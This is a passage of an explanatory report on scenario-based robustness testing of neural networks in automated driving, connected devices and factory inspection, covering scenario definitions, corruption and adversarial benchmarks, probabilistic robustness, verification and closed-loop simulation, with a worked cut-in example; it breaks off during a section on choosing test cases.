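# Scenario-based testing of robust deep learning in self-driving cars, the Internet of Things and smart manufacturing

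## What a scenario-based robustness test is

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from example data by adjusting many layers of numerical weights. Car makers use such networks to find vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Operators of the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices such as cameras, meters and thermostats) use them to detect malicious traffic, and manufacturers use them to spot defective parts on a production line. In all three settings, the network will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data. A scenario-based robustness test checks beforehand how the system handles such inputs. Engineers describe a situation, put the system into it, make the conditions worse in a controlled way and record whether the system still does its job.

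Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that a network which labels every pixel of an image could be computing any of a vast number of functions, too many to analyse exhaustively. Inspecting the network therefore cannot settle whether it is robust. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, accept that driving long distances and counting crashes works for testing driver-assistance systems, but consider it too expensive as proof for higher levels of automation, so they propose deliberately varying the operating situations.

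### The parts of the experiment

Every such experiment has six parts. The entries in this table are invented, but typical.

| Part | Car | Connected devices | Factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System under test | Motorway driving function: camera, network, brakes | Intrusion detector on a home router | Inspection camera, network and reject arm |
| Scenario | A slower car cuts in | Infected cameras flood a server with requests | A batch of castings with hairline cracks passes the camera |
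| Disturbance | Fog | Loss of one packet in ten | A lamp at half brightness |
| Oracle (the pass/fail rule) | No contact with the other car | Alarm within 10 s | The arm rejects every cracked part |
| Measure | Share of runs without a collision | Share of floods detected, false alarms per day | Share of cracked parts that slip through |
| Population | All cut-ins on the roads where the function may operate | Traffic in every home with the router | Everything the line will make next year |

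Defining the oracle takes more thought than the table suggests. Menzel and colleagues note that a fully specified situation becomes a test case only once someone adds the expected behaviour, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, also calls for the acceptable variations around that behaviour. "No contact" is easy to check, but it passes a car that never moves (a false acceptance) and fails one that another driver hits from behind (a false rejection), so a usable oracle needs more conditions.

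The population, meaning the situations the system will actually meet, is easy to forget because engineers can run tests without defining it. An engineer who runs 500 foggy cut-ins learns about those 500, but whether the result holds for fog in general depends on how she chose them. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the population from the sample that developers hold, and they warn that estimates from the sample may be biased as well as uncertain.

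### Robustness, and three ways to lose it

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those used to develop it. A car is robust to rain if it brakes as reliably in rain as on a dry day. A traffic detector can likewise be robust to congestion, and an inspection camera to vibration. Neural networks have a poor reputation for robustness. Abrecht and colleagues use the word "brittleness" for the networks' tendency to change a prediction drastically when the input changes but its meaning does not. They mention a network that classified a picture of a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over it.

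Testers distinguish three kinds of difference. A corruption is a natural degradation of the input. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make the model err. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

| | Car | Connected devices | Factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | Fog or sensor noise in the camera image | Lost or late packets | A smear of oil on the lens |
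| Adversarial example | A printed patch that makes a detector miss a stop sign | Malicious traffic with padding that makes it resemble a video call | A pattern on a cracked part that makes the classifier pass it |
| Distribution shift | Electric scooters, absent from older training data | A firmware update that changes how every thermostat reports | A new supplier whose metal reflects more light |

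These three kinds of robustness overlap. Fog is a corruption when an engineer adds it to a clear image, and a distribution shift when a car that learned to drive in Arizona moves to a foggy coast. A corruption or an adversarial example changes a particular input, while a distribution shift changes the whole collection of inputs. Adversarial examples also involve an opponent who looks for the worst case, so good average performance under random noise is little evidence of robustness to them. Abrecht and colleagues remark that training against adversarial examples can reduce robustness to some corruptions. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the network is robust to.

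### From a sentence to a set of numbers

The usual vocabulary for scenarios comes from work around PEGASUS, a German project on automated driving. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) describes the project as a joint effort by vehicle makers, suppliers, tool vendors, certification organisations and research institutes to define standard quality-assurance methods. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) summarises the project's model, which sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers: road geometry, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and digital information such as maps. A car cutting in belongs to the fourth layer and fog to the fifth, so a tester can vary one while keeping the other constant.

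Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer defined three levels of detail for scenarios, because experts need sentences to discuss hazards while a simulator needs numbers. At the *functional* level, the cut-in is described in a sentence: on a motorway, a slower car moves into the lane of the ego car (the car under test) a short way ahead. At the *logical* level, each term becomes one or more parameters with a range, for instance an ego speed of 20 to 30 m/s, a speed of 15 to 25 m/s for the other car, and a gap of 10 to 40 m. The *concrete* level fixes one value for each parameter, such as 25 m/s, 18 m/s and 20 m, and only scenarios at this level can be run.

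One logical scenario contains many concrete ones. In steps of 1 m/s and 1 m, the three ranges above give 11 × 11 × 31 = 3,751 combinations. Ten grades of visibility would raise that to 37,510, so testers use search methods to choose among them. Some combinations are not worth running. If the two speeds vary independently and uniformly, the other car is faster than the ego car in about one draw in eight, so the gap never closes and the run passes whatever the network does. The 2018 definition allows a condition that the other car be slower than the ego car, which would rule these runs out. However, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) report in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that practitioners did not adopt such conditions and that OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format, therefore left them out of its logical scenarios.

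The same authors trace a fourth level, the *abstract* scenario, which sits between functional and logical, to a definition from 2021. It was therefore not among the original three, although Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, credit PEGASUS with all four. An abstract scenario is a machine-readable list of constraints. In a cut-in, for example, the other car must start in the neighbouring lane and end in the ego car's lane, ahead and slower. Software then looks for motions that satisfy the list. Bartocci and colleagues give an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another and finishes 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the same lane, and their program works out how it gets there. Neurohr and colleagues observe that drawing values from the ranges of a logical scenario yields thousands of test specifications in seconds,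 whereas finding a motion that satisfies a set of constraints can be slow or, in some logics, undecidable. Constraints are better suited to checking whether a recorded drive contained a cut-in.

Even a concrete scenario does not specify how the tested car will react. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the scenario before a run, which fixes the starting scene and the settings of the other actors, from the complete sequence of scenes after it, which also includes the car's reactions.

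All these scenarios should lie inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions (weather, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road) in which designers intend the system to work. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, gives an example of a narrow domain. Drivers may activate such a system only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h and the amended one allows up to 130 km/h, so an ego car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is within the domain only under the amended text.

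Fog complicates this because the regulation lists inclement weather among the events that call for handing control back to the driver, and it ties the system's maximum speed to current environmental and sensor conditions. In thick enough fog, the right test may therefore be whether the car slowed down or signaled the driver to take over in time, which an oracle that checks only the braking would miss. The designers have to define "thick enough", but Abrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every relevant property of an open road.

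### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded data to the system and compare its outputs with the recording, for instance with the path that a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car and so determine the next input. If the human driver braked in a recording of the cut-in, the next frame shows the gap that the human left, however late the network brakes. In a closed loop, the gap shrinks by 0.7 m for every tenth of a second that the ego car fails to brake. The distinction also applies to the other two fields. For example, a detector can classify stored traffic in an open-loop test, or it can block connections on a live network in a closed-loop test and face whatever the attacker tries next.

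Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they also often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the recorded driver chose a different one. Closed-loop results depend partly on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. The lane-keeping regulation prescribes some tests on tracks and public roads, but research practice largely matches the claim in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that safety confines closed-loop evaluation to simulation.

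How far does one predict the other? Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving networks with scores of both kinds. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Distance from the recorded human path, the traditional open-loop measure, predicted nothing useful. Of seven systems, the one with the smallest error (UniAD) had the second-worst driving score. (The rank correlation they report is −0.36; their own table gives about −0.14. With seven systems neither figure differs reliably from zero.)

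A newer open-loop score, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, did much better. It checks a planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress, and across eight systems its ranking correlated with the closed-loop ranking at 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision-avoidance figures of the eight and ranked third in the open loop but fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of loop. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 when slow driving counts against the main score, and 73.86 when slow driving is reported in a separate column and the time limit is more generous. The correlation is based on only eight systems, and the closed-loop ranking came from a simulator.

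### One cut-in, worked through

The ego car travels at 25 m/s. Another car moves into its lane 20 m ahead at 18 m/s and holds that speed, so the gap closes at 7 m/s. Once the ego car's software has registered the other car, it brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. The gap therefore shrinks by

7 × delay + 7² / (2 × 6) metres,

where the second term, about 4.1 m, is the ground lost during braking. With a delay of 1 s the loss is about 11 m. Nearly 9 m remain, and the run passes. If fog stretches the delay to 2.5 s, the loss would be about 21.6 m, more than the gap, and the cars touch at a closing speed of roughly 4.4 m/s. The longest delay that avoids contact is (20 − 4.1) / 7, or about 2.3 s.

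The delay comes from missed detections. Suppose that the camera delivers ten frames a second, that the tracking software accepts a new car only after the network has detected it in five consecutive frames, and that detections are independent from frame to frame. If the network detects the car in 80% of frames, the average wait is about 1 s. If fog lowers the rate to 62.5%, the average wait is about 2.5 s. A loss of 17.5 percentage points in a model-level score has moved the average case across the limit.

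Waits vary around the average from run to run, and under these assumptions the software exceeds the limit in about 6% of runs in clear air and 42% in fog. A single run in clear air could therefore end in a collision, and a single run in fog is more likely than not to pass. Each run only passes or fails, so estimating how often the system fails in this scenario takes repeated runs. The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that frames are independent. Fog that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next, which would change the distribution of waits even if the detection rate stayed the same.

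Small changes in other parameters matter just as much. If the fog and the 2.5 s delay stay the same but the ego speed drops to 24.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 19.8 m and the network passes the test with about 20 cm to spare. The same network with the same error fails at a speed 0.5 m/s higher. Results therefore need to be reported with their parameter values, and a given drop in detection rate does not always produce the same increase in collisions.

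The last step is to apply the oracle again. The United Nations regulation forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it treats collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent contact. In this scenario, that point comes after about 2.2 s without braking. In the 2021 text, as the legal website Lexploria reproduces it, the regulation's cut-in clause applies only if the other car is slower than the automated one and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before a defined reference point. Whether the collision in fog counts against the system therefore depends partly on how visible that movement was.

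### Three meanings of "feasible"

Researchers call a method feasible on very different grounds. This report distinguishes three such claims, using working labels that do not come from any standard.

*Demonstration* is the claim that the method worked once. One genuine run, such as the clear-air run with the 1 s delay, is enough to show that a camera, a network and a set of brakes can handle this cut-in.

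*Workability* is the claim that the method works under the conditions and limits of use. For the car, that means the whole range of speeds and gaps, all the weather in the operational design domain, and the computer that fits in the vehicle. An intrusion detector for connected devices illustrates the difference between the two claims. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of connections, it produces ten false alarms in a recorded set of 10,000, which looks excellent. On a network with a million connections a day, it produces a thousand a day, so the staff will switch it off.

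*Acceptable risk* is the claim that the method fails rarely enough, given the harm each failure does. This claim depends on how often the scenario occurs, which no scenario test measures. If 6% of runs end in a collision, drivers who meet such a cut-in every 1,000 km would collide about once every 17,000 km, while those who meet it every million km would collide about once every 17 million km. The risk also depends on how severe each collision is, since one at 4.4 m/s does less harm than one at 25 m/s. The regulation's requirement that a lane-keeping system be "free of unreasonable risks" is a claim of this third kind.

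There are four views on which tests count as evidence for claims of robustness, and they differ largely on how far a result applies beyond the test itself. Some people test the model alone on altered data, which allows exact, repeatable comparisons over thousands of inputs, and trust that a network with fewer errors makes a safer product. Others test the whole system in simulated and staged scenarios, arguing that an error matters only through what the brakes, the router or the reject arm then does. A third group trusts neither method and counts failures among the cases met in real operation, though serious failures may be too rare to count before many people have been exposed to them. A fourth group thinks no single source is enough and wants a safety case, a structured argument that draws on all of them, though this leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Regulators have begun to lean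 towards the last two views. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the United Nations working group on automated driving explained that its draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs.

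## The case for testing the model on altered data

Engineers who test the model alone take inputs whose correct answers they know, alter them in a controlled way and count how many more mistakes the network makes. They run this test first because it takes little work and its results are easy to compare. Adding artificial fog to a picture of a van does not change the correct answer, so the label on the clean image also applies to every altered copy, and anyone can run the same files through a new network. If the clean and foggy images differ only in the fog, the fog must have caused the extra errors, whereas two real drives in different weather also differ in traffic, light and route. The method also works for the Internet of Things and manufacturing, where engineers can delete packets from stored network traffic or darken photographs of castings.

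*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies twelve kinds of camera degradation, each at five severities, to ten clips of real driving, producing 600 altered clips. These all show the same ten stretches of driving, so the dataset covers camera faults far better than it covers traffic.

### Corruption benchmarks

Most of these tests derive from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by altering images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of every test image. Networks should not train on these images, because the aim is to see how they handle corruptions they have not seen. Later work has not always followed this rule.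 *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that adaptation halved its driving model's average path error under corruption, but the model had received part of the test data beforehand.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption *c*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5).

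The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise (random speckle) and 56.5% of images with altered brightness, averaged over the severities. ResNet-50, a later network, has CE values of 80 and 57 for these corruptions, so it misclassifies about 0.80 × 88.6 = 71% and 0.57 × 56.5 = 32%. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, and its mCE is 76.7.

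Much of that lead over AlexNet comes from better accuracy on clean images. To remove this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's clean error before dividing. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 percentage points and AlexNet's by 45, so the better network loses slightly more accuracy. Across the 15 corruptions, they found almost no change in this relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

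The mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although a car's camera is exposed to changes in brightness every day and to frosted glass almost never. Engineers can therefore use it to rank networks, but not to support a claim that a network's risk is acceptable.

### What the driving versions found

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, altered images from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They tested two camera-based detectors, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, on eleven disturbances with strengths drawn at random from five levels. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On clean images the detectors scored 29.8 and 31.7 for cars. Strong sunlight lowered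 these scores by at most 2.5 points, while rain and fog brought both down to about 17 or 18. Three kinds of sensor noise reduced them to between 2.6 and 6.4, and snow to 2.1 and 3.5. However, no physical scale equates level-3 snow with level-3 rain, so part of the gap between their scores may reflect how the software draws each one.

Robo3D is a common benchmark for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), its eight corruptions include fog, missing beams and crosstalk between sensors, and the main score is again the mCE. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests each sensor separately in detectors that combine cameras with lidar, and concludes from the results that the lidar plays a crucial role.

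Detection scores don't measure how altered data affects driving. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The paper evaluates a repair that adjusts a network while it drives, but it also reports how each network performs without the repair. The table gives the results without it, from open-loop tests on nuScenes. Each cell shows the average distance between the planned and recorded paths in metres, then the percentage of planned paths that would hit something. The four image corruptions are at the highest of five severities. The last column combines motion blur with random errors of about 1 m in position and 2° in heading.

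| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Blur and position error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 / 1.61 | 5.29 / 5.13 | 5.77 / 5.38 | 7.69 / 6.58 | 4.06 / 2.42 | 3.94 / 3.08 |
| UniAD | 0.94 / 0.29 | 1.38 / 0.95 | 1.03 / 0.32 | 1.18 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 1.68 / 1.30 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 1.14 / 0.77 |
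| SparseDrive* | 1.13 / 0.30 | 1.50 / 1.30 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 1.26 / 0.76 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 1.03 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.26 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.26 | 0.63 / 0.19 |

*SparseDrive's clean and noise figures use a different scoring method, so they compare with each other but not with the rest of its row.

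In snow, CoIRL-AD's path error rises by only a centimetre, but its collision rate triples. A tester who reported only the path error would miss the increase in collisions.

On the NAVSIM benchmark, Fang and colleagues tested seven networks with Gaussian noise at the highest severity. Scores are out of 100.

| | DiffusionDrive | WoTE | DriveLaW | DriveVLA-W0 | GoalFlow | LTF | MeanFuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
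| Clean | 88.0 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 87.1 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| Noise | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 |

The network with the lowest clean score, DriveVLA-W0, came second under noise.

Finally, they ran five networks in a closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes, with the same noise. As Wang and colleagues explain in their comparison of open-loop and closed-loop scores, Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A completed route with one vehicle collision therefore scores 60.

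| Network | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noise | Routes with a collision, clean | Routes with a collision, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

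All five networks drove worse with noisy cameras, which supports measuring the effects of damaged input, but ten routes are too few to rank the networks. None of the five appears in the two earlier tables, so the results cannot show whether the networks that lose the most performance on recorded data also lose the most when driving.

### Worst cases within a budget

Tests of adversarial robustness search for the most harmful alteration within a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the tester allows. Under the most common rule, called L∞, no pixel may change by more than the budget, ε. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 5 lets a pixel with value 100 take any value from 95 to 105, a change a person would hardly notice.

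The fast gradient sign method does the search in one step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it.

Li and colleagues ran both attacks on their two detectors with a budget of 5, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. FCOS3D fell from 29.8 to 8.3 after the one-step attack and to 3.9 after ten steps, nearly as low as under their artificial snow. The one-step attack did more damage to PGD-Det, leaving it at 8.8, compared with 19.6 after ten steps. Ten well-chosen steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the attack probably had poor settings for that detector, and a network may appear robust only because the attack was weak.

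Testers often summarise such results as an *attack success rate*. For detectors, Li and colleagues define it as

(n₀ − n₁) / n₀,

where n₀ is the number of vehicles detected in the original images and n₁ the number detected after the attack. If a detector finds 200 cars before and 50 after, the rate is 75%. They also stuck printed patches on a simulated car. In one test, an optimised patch achieved a success rate of 86.5% against a detector called YoloV5, but a patch with a random pattern achieved 75.4%. Most of the effect apparently came from covering part of the car, and without the random patch as a control, the attack would have looked far cleverer than it was.

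An attack's success rate also depends on its budget, so reports should give both. *AD²* (2026), which studies attacks on two driving networks in a closed loop, lists budgets of 4 and 8 for one attack.

### Random perturbations and proofs

On a factory line with no attacker, the worst possible vibration may matter less than how often ordinary vibration causes an error. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sets out how to measure this. The tester chooses an input *x*, a set of permitted perturbations (such as all images within a distance γ of *x*) and a probability distribution over the set. The failure probability is then

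p = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) ),

where x′ is a randomly perturbed copy of *x* and *f* is the network's output. *Probabilistic robustness* is 1 − p, the share of perturbations that leave the output unchanged. The formula compares the output with the network's own earlier answer rather than with the truth, so a network that is consistently wrong about *x* counts as robust.

The simplest way to estimate p is to try many random perturbations. If 20 of 10,000 change the output, p is about 0.2%. If none of *n* do, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials for a single image. For such rare failures, Zhao describes adaptive multi-level splitting, which keeps the perturbations that came closest to changing the output, generates new ones around them and repeats. If a tenth survive at each of six stages,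 the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and it takes far fewer trials.

*Formal verification* is used to try to prove that no perturbation in the set changes the output. One method carries ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the permitted perturbations keep *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so no perturbation in the set can change a decision that depends only on whether the output is positive. But the ranges tend to be too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. For a − a, it returns −0.2 to 0.2 instead of zero. These errors build up over many layers, and the proof may fail even for a robust network. Exact solvers avoid this problem but become very slow on large networks.

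Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that verification gives a lower bound on adversarial robustness and attacks give an upper bound. If a proof rules out harmful changes up to size 2 and an attack succeeds at size 6, the smallest harmful change is between those sizes.

If one perturbation in a billion changes the output, random sampling will almost certainly miss it and make the network look extremely robust, while a verifier will be unable to certify the network. The failure to certify matters if an attacker might search for that perturbation. Zhao argues that without an attacker, it is usually enough to keep p, the probability that a random perturbation changes the output, below an acceptable threshold. Unlike a proof, this threshold is meaningful only if the chosen distribution of perturbations resembles the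 disturbances that occur in use.

In their basic form, both methods assess robustness only around a single input. To cover a whole application, the tester must average the local results over inputs sampled from the distribution that will occur in operation. Zhao notes that most work on probabilistic robustness concerns image classification and that, as of 2025, the field had no standard benchmark.

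### Does robustness carry over, and what does it cost?

Robustness to one disturbance is a poor guide to robustness to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur failed to protect networks from other types. Robustness also varies between types of attack. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), an ordinary network classified only 8% of images correctly under L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel, but 66% under L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change. A network trained against attacks classified 45.7% correctly under the L2 attacks.

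In the nuScenes results, too, similar collision rates under four conditions did not predict the rates under a fifth. DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive have nearly the same rates on clean images and under noise, fog and snow, but with blur and position errors, DistillDrive's rate is 0.77% and DiffusionDrive's is 0.26%.

Some protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples made networks considerably more stable under everyday perturbations, even though attackers had already found a way around the defence. However, Zhao reports that existing ways of training for probabilistic robustness improve adversarial robustness very little.

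Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on clean data, depending on the method, so that accuracy is worth checking. Hendrycks and Dietterich review one study in which training on several blurs could slightly reduce performance, and another in which training on noisy images could make a network underfit. They also present three methods and architectures that improved corruption robustness without losing accuracy. Fang and colleagues found that their repair did not worsen performance on clean images. On average across five networks, path error fell by 1.9% and collisions by 3.4%.

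### Do the alterations match what happens in use?

Critics of these tests doubt that software-made disturbances resemble real ones. Li and colleagues note that attackers cannot make pixel-by-pixel changes in the physical world, so the team also tested patches and painted textures.

The same doubt applies to weather. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on real recordings from two winter driving datasets and grouped the frames by the amount of falling snow. Detection tended to improve as snowfall increased, because cars in the snowier frames returned more laser points, whereas simulation studies typically find that it gets steadily worse. They suspect that settled snow enlarges the cars' surfaces and scatters more light back to the sensor, though they have yet to test this physically. Simulations mostly model snow in the air and leave out settled snow.

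Corruption benchmarks leave out some other shifts, such as a move to a new city. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on drives from Boston. On unaltered images, its path error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The standard version of SparseDrive, trained on both cities, had an error of only 0.63 m in the heaviest artificial fog.

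Defenders of model-level tests can point out that Yang and Bos needed altered data to explain their own result. The researchers removed the snowflakes from the recordings, left the cars unchanged and ran the detectors again. Average precision rose by 6.7% on the snowier dataset, so falling snow did harm detection there, but the trend across snowfall levels remained. Real recordings alone could not have separated the effect of falling snow from whatever else caused the trend.

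Defenders also argue that a poor set of alterations should be replaced with a better one. Some researchers now use rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise, and others check their results on real weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for example, adds 442 fog samples from the DENSE dataset to its artificial rain, fog and sunlight. This is a good answer for disturbances somebody has already recorded, but the settled snow shows how easily a simulation can omit something nobody thought to include.

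Even with a perfect set of alterations, testing would measure only the network. Zhao, who advocates probabilistic robustness, accepts that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. Zhao also considers how to rigorously convert model-level figures into system failure rates an open research question.

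## The case for testing the whole system in simulated and staged scenarios

People who test the whole system point out that a network's output passes through other software before the car brakes. A model-level test counts a missed detection as one error whenever it happens, but its effect on the system depends on the timing. In the worked cut-in, if the network misses the other car in the fifth frame, the tracking software restarts its count of five consecutive detections, and the system loses half a second and 3.5 m of gap. If the miss comes a few frames later, when the software is already tracking the other car, it can estimate where that car has gone and the miss has no effect.

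*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated crash of Baidu Apollo, an open-source system for driverless cars, in which one part of the system made another part's error worse. Apollo's perception software did not reliably detect a stopped car until it was about 20 m away. Apollo could have stopped in about 6.5 m at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², but the software that optimises its path for comfort prevented full braking, and it hit the stopped car. A test of the detector alone would have shown the late detection, but not whether it would lead to a crash.

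A system can also fail when its perception is accurate. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car can detect an aggressive cut-in correctly and still respond badly, for instance by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. In a factory, a correct inspection result can arrive too late. If parts pass the camera 20 cm apart on a belt moving at 1 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s makes the reject arm remove the wrong part.

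Simulation lets testers run the complete system in a closed loop in situations that would be too dangerous to try with people, and repeat a near miss with the gap one metre shorter. They can also stage some of these situations with a real car on a test track. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two methods. Its staff record a manoeuvre on a closed track with real vehicles at safe distances, then change the other car's position or speed in the simulator until the taxi has to brake or swerve urgently. They use mannequins instead of pedestrians when even the recording would be too risky.

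### Where the scenarios come from

Hazard analysis starts from a list of what could go wrong. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) derives six scenarios this way, including an aggressive cut-in, an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line and a child who runs out between parked cars. Every test traces back to a named hazard, but the list leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

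Crash records show what happens on the road, but Kusano and colleagues caution that police reports contain little detail about how the vehicles moved before the crash and that some types of crash go unreported. Waymo therefore also uses naturalistic driving studies, which put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and so capture near misses as well.

Driving logs supply realistic values for the scenario parameters. For its cut-in test, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded traffic.

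Kim and colleagues used a less common source for scenarios, the code of the system under test. Apollo's planning software sorts traffic situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights, and allows 80 transitions between them, including staying in the same type. The team could test only 30 of these transitions, mostly because their simulator's maps lacked details the others needed. They combined the 30 with 32 behaviours of one other car to produce 712 starting scenarios.

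Even a long list of scenarios leaves some out. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco, its engineers compared traffic in the two places. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so they added scenarios in which somebody breaks away from a crowd. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Then they checked the list against 419 collisions from simulations of what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. The list did not cover 106 of them, 46 of which involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unfamiliar ways.

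A tester has to write each scenario in a language that the simulator's software can process. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the tester specifies what each road user does. Scenic lets the tester give probability distributions, so that each run draws a different scene. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the tester states conditions and leaves the movements open. Bartocci and colleagues built their program for OpenSCENARIO DSL. Its logic solver first finds a rough plan that meets the conditions, and a motion planner turns the plan into paths that cars could drive. A monitor then checks the finished run, because the cars may have departed from the plan.

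### Choosing cases from a grid or a sample

The simplest way to choose concrete cases is to divide each parameter into steps and combine them. Chandra Shekar and Arab do this for pedestrians and cyclists, with 7 speeds for the car, 5 speeds for the pedestrian or cyclist, 8 approach angles, 9 distances and 6 moments at which that person appears. They ran a little over 1,000 of the 15,120 possible combinations. Their 100% coverage means that each value occurred at least once, which nine well-chosen runs could achieve. *Combinatorial testing* sets a higher standard, such as including every pair of values, which would take at least 9 × 8 = 72 runs. Including every group of three would take far more.

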